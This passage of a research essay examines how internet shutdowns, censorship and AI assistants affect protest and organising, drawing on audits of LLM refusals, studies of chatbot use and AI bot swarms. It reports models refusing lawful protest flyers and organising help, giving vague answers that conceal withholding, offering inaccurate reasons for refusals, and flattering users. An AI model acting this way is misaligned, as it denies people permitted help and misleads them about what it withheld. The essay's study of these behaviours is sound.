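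On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram, because they had not registered under new rules. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online. On 8 September, thousands protested in the capital, Kathmandu, and security forces killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day, crowds set fire to the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

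Protesters then used Discord, a chat service the government had banned, to debate who should lead the country. More than 100,000 people belonged to the main server, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September, after negotiations between the president, the army and representatives of the protesters. The discussion helped protesters without an established leader agree on a candidate. But only a small share of the server's members voted, people outside Nepal could join, and the poll had no legal force.

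The ban probably helped bring out the first crowd, because it gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day. It is less likely to have brought down the government by itself, because by the time Oli resigned, the ban was over and the protesters were angry about the killings. In Madagascar the following month, youth protests that began over water and power cuts also ended with the president losing power, though there was no comparable ban.

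### Shutdowns that governments survived

Egypt and Nepal are memorable partly because their governments fell, but very few governments fall to protest in any year. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Many had purposes other than stopping protests, such as preventing cheating in school exams or hiding military operations, but even shutdowns during mass protests have had very different outcomes.

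| Country and date | What the government cut | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Almost all internet access for five days | The president resigned |
| Sudan, June 2019 | Most internet access for about five weeks | The generals agreed to share power |
| Iran, November 2019 | Almost all internet access for about a week | The government survived |
| Belarus, August 2020 | Much internet access for about three days | The president survived |
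| Kazakhstan, January 2022 | Most internet access for about five days | The president survived |
| Bangladesh, July 2024 | Mobile internet for about ten days | The prime minister fled in August |
| Nepal, September 2025 | 26 platforms for less than a week | The prime minister resigned |
| Iran, January 2026 | Almost all internet access for weeks | The government crushed the protests |

These cases are a selection, so the proportion of governments that fell means little. The table also cannot show whether a shutdown helped or hurt a government, because governments are most likely to order one when they are already in danger.

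Iran has used internet shutdowns repeatedly. In November 2019, after a sudden rise in fuel prices led to nationwide protests, the government cut almost all access to the internet while security forces killed hundreds of people. In 2022, after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police, the government blocked Instagram and WhatsApp and restricted mobile internet. Protests continued for months but did not bring down the government.

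The most severe case began on 8 January 2026, when the government cut nearly all internet access during protests that had started over the collapse of the currency. Security forces killed more than 3,000 people, even by the official count. The protests subsided, and the government stayed in power.

Iranians knew about each of these shutdowns, so a shutdown that people can see does not reliably defeat the government that orders it. In Egypt the army declined to fire on the crowds, while in Iran the security forces shot at them. A shutdown can also make killing easier to hide. In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes found that network disruptions during Syria's civil war coincided with more killing by government forces. If the disruptions helped to hide that killing, a shutdown may do more to stop people from learning, or showing the world, what is happening to them than to stop them from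 finding each other.

Sudan is better evidence that people can organise without the internet. The generals cut access after their forces killed more than 100 people at a protest camp in Khartoum on 3 June 2019. Organisers turned to leaflets, text messages and neighbourhood committees, and on 30 June huge crowds marched in several cities. Within a week, the generals had agreed to share power with civilians, although foreign governments were also pressing them to. However, the committees existed before the shutdown, and a population that relied on its phones for everything might not have similar groups to turn to.

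Shutdowns can also change the kind of protest. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared protest before and after shutdowns in India. Violent protest tended to increase, while the effects on peaceful protest were less consistent. He suggests that people can still start a riot when they cannot communicate because it needs less planning than a peaceful march.

### Why quiet filtering provokes less resistance

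The evidence supports a rough pattern in which a sudden, visible closure can provoke people, though they are often defeated anyway, while quiet, selective filtering seldom provokes anyone. Common knowledge helps explain the difference. When Facebook stops working across a country, every user notices and knows that the others have noticed too. When a censor deletes one post, its author may notice, but most would-be readers never learn that it existed. Egypt's rulers took advantage of the same difference when they made loaves smaller instead of raising the price of bread.

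Closing a channel also gives people who had no interest in politics a reason to complain, and it takes away their usual distractions. Removing selected content mainly affects people who were already interested in the subject. They may be angry, but they are few, and they know that other people are not losing anything they value.

Filtering goes unnoticed only while people have nothing to compare it with. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula used weekly surveys of East German television viewers to study the weeks before the 1989 revolution, when state television played down the flight of East Germans to the West. Viewers who could see contrary reports on West German television were more likely to disapprove of the censored news than those who could not.

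The evidence that visible blocking provokes people is much stronger than the evidence that quiet filtering stops them from organising. Researchers can count the people who installed a VPN after Instagram was blocked, but they have no way to know how many marches would have happened without the filtering.

### How much of this applies to AI intermediaries?

AI intermediaries could make quiet filtering much cheaper and more precise. In 2011, Chinese users could easily get past automated keyword filters by writing a word that sounded or looked like the banned one. "River crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese, stood for the official slogan of a "harmonious society". Human censors understood this wordplay, but companies had to pay them to read posts. An AI model can recognise many disguised meanings without a person reading each post.

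AI filtering can also leave fewer traces. The Chinese sites that King and colleagues monitored often displayed a notice where a post had been, which let the researchers tell censorship from a technical fault. A summary that leaves out a coworker's call to strike has no such notice. The coworker sees that his message arrived, and the reader sees a summary that looks complete, so neither has a reason to complain. An assistant that openly refuses a request is easier to notice, at least for the person who made it.

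In Russia, people protested less where they were divided between two networks, even though both carried the news. Personal assistants that give each user a different version of the same conversation could divide people further, although no one has tested whether this would have a similar effect. But assistants that many people share could make coordination easier, as VK did.

People's habit of using AI may limit what a government can do with it. If millions of people use an assistant for work, shopping and advice, blocking it would cause the kind of disruption that sent Instagram users looking for VPNs. A government would therefore have good reason to keep the assistant running and change what information it omits. Companies might resist some of those changes, as Sina did, if they thought users would notice and move to a competitor.

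Unlike in the feared case, none of these governments controlled every channel. Egyptians had mosques, the Sudanese had neighbourhood committees, and East Germans had West German television. These cases suggest that if AI intermediaries handled most messages but people still met at work and in the street, organising would become harder but not impossible. They are a much weaker guide to a society in which people also meet mainly through AI, or in which cameras and software identify everyone who gathers.

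The evidence also covers too short a period to show whether a loss would last. Chen and Yang followed their students for 18 months, and most shutdowns end within weeks. Encouragingly, the students' habits changed quickly once they had a reason to look at uncensored news, but researchers from outside the system gave them both the reason and the software.

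## Do today's AI systems help or hinder people who want to organise?

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 study in which researchers asked ten commercial AI models for protest flyers, satirical limericks and opinions on whether to join protests. The Board is a group of outside experts that rules on what Meta should allow on its platforms, though Meta had no role in the study. Many models criticised some governments more readily than others, which matters to anyone who relies on AI to help organise a protest. But a model's refusal to write a flyer does not stop people from contacting one another.

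### Which governments will a model criticise?

The researchers made seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the ruling party, in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

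| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Make a protest flyer; write a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Say yes or no: has the target done a good job, are there good reasons to join a protest against it, should I support it? | 41% | 41% |
| Argue that violence against the target is justified; write a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence | 94% | 92% |

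The widely reported figures of 34% and 14% therefore cover only two of the seven requests. For those two, the models differed enormously.

| Model (developer) | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
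| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

A separate table about Taiwan conflicts with some of these rates, including the zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Rearranging the labels for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models would make the numbers consistent, so a labelling mistake is the most likely explanation.

Models generally refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, and some gave the possibility of protest as a reason. As the Board warns, such explanations are unreliable. In response to one request about Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not make protest flyers about any political figure in any country. It then made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

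Taiwan protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which is hard to explain if the models have simply absorbed each country's laws. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Many governments and companies treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims it, and the models may have picked up that caution.

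When models did give an opinion on protesting, they were more likely to advise against it where the government was restrictive. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of those advising against it in permissive places. This may be good advice for someone in Saudi Arabia. But protest is dangerous partly because few people join in, so it will stay dangerous if everyone follows the same cautious advice.

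All the study's requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, so the results don't show what a Thai speaker in Bangkok would get. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use, and they switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample included only ten places. The odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, but the plausible range runs from under 3 to 27. The Board does not claim to know what caused the difference.

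### Do models refuse organising more than criticism?

The Board's requests mostly concerned criticising a government, which a person can do without organising anybody. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* separates criticism from organising. Its researchers wrote 216 lawful, non-violent political requests, varying whether the user wanted to express an opinion or mobilise others, whether the message supported or opposed the government, and whether the events took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. To change the setting, they changed only the names of the cities and the government.

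| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented country | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 59.7% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 48.6% |

The percentages are refusal rates. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the researchers changed the names to those of Chinese cities.

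The Chinese models often refused to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people behind one. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found about China's human censors, who removed posts about collective action whether the posts supported or opposed the government. But the models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors seemed to be. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody.

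American models are not neutral either. The published rates imply that they refused about 45% of requests for help organising in China, but none of the same requests set in a democracy. They also distinguished more sharply between the two sides. When requests moved from opinion to organising, their refusal rate rose by about 7 percentage points for pro-government requests and 22 points for anti-government ones.

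It is less certain that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests in general. The researchers compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity and found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political ones. With only eight models, this could easily be due to chance, and the difference vanished when the researchers left out two of the American models. The comparison of Chinese and foreign cities is much stronger evidence because it uses the same request and the same model.

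Counting refusals can also miss other ways of not helping. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models gave a vague answer or pointed to official channels, without openly refusing, in 23% of their political responses, compared with 2% in English. An organiser who gets such an answer may not realise that the model has withheld anything.

### Where the refusals come from

Training data, company policy and legal orders can each shape what a model says about politics. Their effects are hard to separate because companies publish little about how they train their models.

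The best evidence about training data comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched a large public collection of web text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents closely matched such articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites from the training data would leave most of this text in place.

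To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small open model further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers about China without knowing which language each came from, and 75% of the time they judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China's government. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese about half the time. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which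 was asked whether China is a democracy and answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the main findings hold for newer models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

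Speakers of smaller languages may be the most exposed, because their languages have less independent text to dilute the official version. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, the language of a minority that the Chinese government has subjected to mass detention. The *Nature* researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way, but some may try now that the effect is public.

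Training data cannot explain everything, however. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places while Gemini 3 Flash refused none, although Google probably trained both on similar text. Later decisions about how a model should behave must account for some of the difference. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its models often declined to give political opinions. OpenAI's usage policies have for years restricted political campaigning and lobbying, which could cover some ordinary organising.

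Legal orders are easiest to find in China, where rules issued in 2023 require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A technical standard published the next year set a test in which a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers who expect worse punishment for answering a forbidden question than for refusing a permitted one have reason to err towards refusal. This would fit the broad refusals described above, especially since three of the Chinese models correctly classified 95% of the critical requests as involving no organising when the researchers asked for a classification instead of an answer.

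Governments elsewhere have intervened too. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks about Turkey, so the order evidently had not made that model more cautious for users abroad. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July 2026 on a policy against ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Such a policy could discourage hidden bias, but it would also give officials a say in which answers count as distorted.

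### Has AI already blocked people from organising?

Automated moderation has removed political speech by mistake. Meta's image-matching system took down a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man, because a reviewer had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, which it decided in 2022.

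A mistake in May 2021 came closer to interfering with organising. During clashes between Israeli police and Palestinians at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, Instagram hid search results for the mosque's hashtag. The consultancy BSR, which Meta hired to investigate, found that a contractor's employee had taken the term from an American sanctions list that included an armed group with a similar name. People could still post, but they had more trouble finding others posting about the same events. A simple word list caused the mistake, and an AI model that took context into account might have avoided it.

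Leaked data suggests that someone in China has been preparing to use AI models for censorship. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a collection of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive posts. The topics marked as highest priority included pollution, food-safety scandals and labour disputes, which often lead to protests. The leak does not show who built the system or whether it ever removed a post.

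The best-known workplace cases are plans that became public before anyone carried them out. The Intercept reported in 2020 that Facebook had promoted a tool that would let employers block words on its workplace chat service, and had given "unionize" as an example. Facebook withdrew the tool after staff objected. In 2022 The Intercept published documents about an internal Amazon messaging app that would have blocked words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". Amazon replied that it had not approved the app and might never launch it.

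Monitoring is better documented than blocking. CNBC reported in 2024 that large American employers, including Walmart and Starbucks, were using AI software from a company called Aware to analyse staff messages. Aware said its analytics tool reported on the mood of groups without naming individuals, though a separate tool for investigations could identify people. CNBC's report did not show that any employer had used the software against a union. American law protects most private-sector workers who discuss pay or unions. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board urged the board to presume that intrusive monitoring is illegal, but her successor withdrew that guidance in February 2025.

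None of these cases shows that an AI system kept workers or protesters from reaching one another. That would take proof that an AI system held back a message because of its content and, preferably, some sign that fewer people turned out as a result. Quiet filtering leaves few traces, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### What AI can do for organisers

The refusal audits are also some of the best evidence that AI helps. On average, the ten models the Board tested produced 86% of the flyers and limericks requested about permissive places and 66% of those about restrictive ones. The American models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* refused no requests for help with lawful organising in a democracy. Most people in free countries can therefore get a competent draft of a petition, leaflet or meeting plan in seconds.

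Organisers in Kenya used AI chatbots in June 2024, during protests against a bill that would have raised taxes. A developer built a version of ChatGPT that answered questions about the bill, so people could ask how a clause would affect them without reading the whole text. Someone else made one that listed corruption scandals involving politicians. The president withdrew the bill the day after crowds broke into parliament and police shot protesters dead. Millions of Kenyans were already angry about prices and corruption, and nobody has measured how much the chatbots contributed to the protests.

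Translation may matter more than drafting, because many organisers can write a leaflet but few can write it in five languages. Suppose 200 of the 500 workers in the invented factory speak only Vietnamese or Spanish, and the employer gives in only when 70% of the workforce, or 350 people, strikes. An organiser who speaks only English cannot win by herself, because she can reach at most 300 workers. With a reliable translation she can reach everyone. She would still want a colleague to check it, because a bad translation could get the date or the demands wrong.

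AI may also help people agree on what to demand. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as an election combines votes, to choose which statements to show the group. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

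The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When participants compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so they were fairly easy to outperform. Groups also ended up less divided than they began, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

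A union could use a system like the one Tessler and colleagues tested to turn hundreds of complaints into a list of demands. But the participants in that study were mostly strangers with nothing at stake, and nobody asked them to act on what they had agreed. A statement that everyone can accept may also be too bland for anyone to strike over. The greatest danger is that members tell the system their private opinions, and an employer who runs it or can get at its records will learn which workers are most discontented.

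A later trial in Kentucky used a related approach on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding county went online to propose ideas for the area's future and vote anonymously on one another's proposals. AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, then sorted and summarised the results. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas. Participants chose to take part, so they may not have been typical. The local government ran the exercise, so it did little to test dissent. Still, the results were public, so how much residents agreed could become common knowledge among them.

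### Running a model without a provider

Organisers who don't trust an AI company can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces), and run it on their own equipment. The developer then cannot read their requests or cut them off. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, even during an internet shutdown, but the most capable ones need expensive hardware that few protest groups own.

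Downloading a model does not remove the restrictions its developer trained into it. The Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud service with the extra filters off, and they still refused about a third of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places. The two small open-weight models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, one American and one Chinese, refused nearly half of the requests for help with organising, more than three times the rate of the American commercial models.

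However, users can retrain open-weight models. In February 2025 the AI company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model kept its reasoning ability. A dissident group would probably lack the skill or money to do this, but it could download a version made by someone it trusted.

This makes it hard for any government or company to deny everyone help with drafting and translation. It does much less to protect communication between people. An organiser can write a good leaflet on a laptop with no connection, but she still needs a way to deliver it, and the workers who receive it may use assistants she did not choose.

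### Refusing to write a leaflet and stopping its delivery

An organiser usually knows when an AI has refused to write her leaflet, so she can write it herself, ask a friend or try another model. She loses some time and perhaps ends up with a worse leaflet. Two of the Board's ten models never refused a flyer about anybody, so a person who could use all ten would always have got one. People organised strikes for two centuries without this help, but refusals would do more harm in a country where everyone had come to depend on AI for writing.

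Blocking a message is different because it happens on the reader's side. As in the earlier factory example, where assistants held back a strike call, the organiser may not know that anything is wrong, and switching her own AI model would not help.

AI systems that summarise messages for readers can change what the messages mean. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarised notifications falsely told some users, under the BBC's name, that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. A large broadcaster noticed the mistake and had the influence to get it fixed, but an organiser might never learn that a summary had changed her message to her colleagues.

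The refusal audits don't test this risk. A suitable test would use pairs of messages that differ only in purpose, such as invitations to a strike meeting and a birthday party, both at eight on Monday. Researchers could send them to accounts whose assistants sort, summarise and answer email, then check whether the assistants preserved the time, place and purpose equally well in both. They would also need to vary the language and country, since the audits found large differences across both. The test would be cheap because it could use invented people and would not need access to anyone's private correspondence.

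## Does AI mediation weaken ties between people or change what they think others believe?

Even an assistant that passes on every message unaltered could make people harder to organise. They might see less of one another because they can ask AI instead, misjudge what others think because machines write much of what they read, or change their own minds after talking to a chatbot. Researchers have recently run large experiments on human contact and persuasion. They have done much less research on what people think others believe, although cascades depend most directly on those beliefs.

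### Who people choose to talk to

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* tested whether help with writing messages changes who talks to whom. The researchers recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions. In each session, 6 to 15 strangers split into groups of three or four and discussed whichever of seven political topics divided them most. After each of four three-minute rounds, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

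In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. One version, called individual assistance, was given only the user's opinion and instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". Relational assistance was also given the other group members' opinions and used them to look for common ground.

The researchers measured sorting by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. The correlation is 1 if people talk only to those who agree with them and about 0 if they mix at random. With relational assistance, it fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, while without AI it stayed level or rose slightly. Individual assistance did not change the correlation significantly, but opinions in different groups moved apart nearly three times as fast as without AI.

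The groups became more mixed because people moved between them, not because they changed their minds. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. Relational assistance seems to have worked by keeping conversations friendly when people disagreed. An on-screen instruction to be cooperative did not have the same effect, but that comparison was not randomised, as the sessions with the instruction took place about nine months after the others.

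These results matter less for strikes and protests than the title might suggest. Militants need to reach moderates, and relational assistance could help the two groups stay in the same conversation. But a group with mixed opinions is not necessarily better at acting together, and people who already agree may act sooner. The participants were also strangers who talked for twelve minutes in all and could choose a new group every three minutes, whereas workers cannot change colleagues so easily.

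Participants in the experiment also readily let AI write for them. AI wrote 37% of the messages in the relational sessions and 45% in the individual ones, and participants made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they used. In a workplace, an assistant that softens every complaint could keep colleagues on good terms while hiding how angry they are.

### Chatbots, loneliness and time with other people

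AI could free up time to spend with other people, or it could replace them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 people who used chatbots every day. One of them, a budgeting worker in Singapore, said AI saved her enough time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Other people may use a chatbot to avoid asking a colleague for help.

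*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

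The differences between these groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who talked to the chatbot by voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. These figures don't isolate the effect of being assigned to a group, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves increased.

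People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month and saw less of other people, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants were not assigned to different amounts of use, so something else may explain the link. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people. Participants as a whole also socialised slightly less by the end, but because all of them used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

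In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person. The researchers measured both at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company. Almost two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

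*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

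Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others and met people in person more often. The effects were small. A typical person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 46th for loneliness and to about the 57th for in-person contact. Time spent working did not change noticeably.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect did not depend on treating it as a friend. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead. Such conversations could matter for organising, because a worker who asks a colleague about a spreadsheet may also hear what the colleague thinks of the new shifts. However, participants explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI in only about 8% of the answers, and in 42% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

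The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, which may have biased their answers. They could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI for two weeks, but less than $6 for one day. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this difference in dropout. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI when they shouldn't have, which would normally make the measured effect too small.

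If the effect is real, it is weak evidence that AI's harm to social ties can be reversed. People saw more of one another within two weeks of losing access to AI, and they were still less lonely two weeks after getting it back. But all of them had friends and habits from before ChatGPT existed, so the trial cannot show what would happen to people who had grown up relying heavily on AI.

Loneliness is also a poor measure of whether people could organise. In the *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily session with an AI companion, though loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites another study in which texting a companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. A companion that fully relieved loneliness might be worse for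 collective action than one that didn't, because lonely people have a reason to seek out others.

How an AI behaves may matter as much as how much time people spend with it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that readily agrees with its users. After three weeks with it, people were less satisfied with their real social lives and almost as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Most people preferred the agreeable style when offered a choice, which gives companies a commercial reason to supply it. An organiser, by contrast, has to ask people to lose pay and sit through meetings with colleagues who disagree with them.

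### How fabricated support shifts a cascade

To act together, people need to know what others want as well as spend time with them, and fake accounts can distort that knowledge without blocking any messages. In the earlier example, the ten people had thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, and then 100%. Suppose they judge the size of the opposition by counting accounts online. Person 1 openly opposes the government, so the others see one opponent among ten accounts. If the government adds ten fake supporters, they see one in twenty, or 5%, so Person 2, who needs to see 10%, keeps quiet.

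The fake accounts have the same effect as a filter that hides half of all dissent. In general, adding *m* fake loyal accounts to *n* real ones reduces the visibility of dissent to *n*/(*n* + *m*).

Fake opponents can have the opposite effect. In the original version of that society, persons 2 and 3 both needed to see 20% opposition before joining, so person 1 protested alone. Two fake opponents would raise visible opposition to three accounts in twelve, or 25%, and persons 2 and 3 would join. The others would then see five in twelve, or 42%, which is enough for persons 4 and 5, and the cascade would continue through person 9. If somebody then exposed the fakes, nine of the ten real people would still be in opposition, and none of them would have a reason to withdraw.

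Suspicion of fake accounts can stop a cascade even when none exist. With the first set of thresholds, suppose everyone assumes that one in ten opposition accounts is fake. Person 2 then counts person 1's 10% as only 9% and keeps quiet. A government might therefore gain from a public scare about fake accounts, whether or not it runs any.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that AI could make such fakes far more convincing. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, operate across platforms and need little human supervision. Older bot networks could be detected because their accounts posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could give each account its own style and schedule, join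 many communities, and make one opinion look popular in all of them.

Schroeder and colleagues describe harms that could happen, which they present as "conditional claims", and their article reports no experiment of its own. As evidence, they cite laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, the use of deepfakes around elections in 2024, and a pro-Kremlin network that publishes many duplicate articles, seemingly to get them into AI training data rather than to reach human readers. These examples show that people are trying to use AI for influence, but not that a swarm has made any population misjudge what its members think.

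The article includes one piece of contrary evidence. During Russia's influence operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive and that AI would remove these limits. AI could plausibly increase the amount of material, but more posts will not help an influence operation if they keep reaching the same few people. The study measured people's own opinions, so it doesn't show whether the posts changed what they thought others believed.

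Schroeder and colleagues also expect some users to leave public platforms for private groups once they stop trusting what they read. This could help organisers, because people in a small group may know which members are real people, but it would also remove a place where everyone could see the same crowd.

### Machine-written posts from real people

*Puppets or partners?* uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people, rather than fake accounts, post messages written by AI. An organiser sends an instruction, such as "oppose the new tax bill", to a central hub. An AI model rewrites it for each member, using that person's background and earlier posts to imitate their style. Members approve their versions with a couple of taps and publish them under their own names. Software then tracks which versions did well and adjusts the next round.

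Parts of this system already exist. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe software that profiles political targets and generates messages. They also record campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Another product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each supporter to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The paper does not measure whether any of these campaigns changed what people thought.

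The case for letting weak groups use such tools is that these groups already compete with paid advertising and influencers. A few dozen residents opposing a company's plans may each post something that nobody sees, but together they might be noticed. AI would also help people who write badly to express their views. The paper compares this use of AI to a labour union, which gives its members more power by combining their efforts.

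The objection to coordinated posting is that readers think they are seeing many independent opinions when one hidden organiser chose what to post and when. Members may hardly have thought about what they post. Some hubs also encourage them to report the political views of friends and neighbours.

The paper sets four conditions for the tools to empower ordinary people: poor groups can use them on much the same terms as rich ones, members can see who is behind each instruction and who pays, members can make real changes to the text, and the operator is publicly accountable. It concludes that the commercial systems it examined fail all four. A union that built its own hub and let members vote on the instructions could meet most of them, though a rich opponent could still afford a bigger hub.

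The ease of posting with AI also creates a problem for organisers. Lohmann argued that the Leipzig marches were informative because marching took effort and carried risk. A post that takes two taps is weak evidence that its author would strike, even if he sincerely agrees with it. If colleagues know this, 300 machine-written posts may do less than 30 handwritten ones to convince them that others would strike. The problem is smaller where the police arrest people for what they post, because posting under one's own name then takes courage, even if a machine wrote the words.

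### When people learn what others really think

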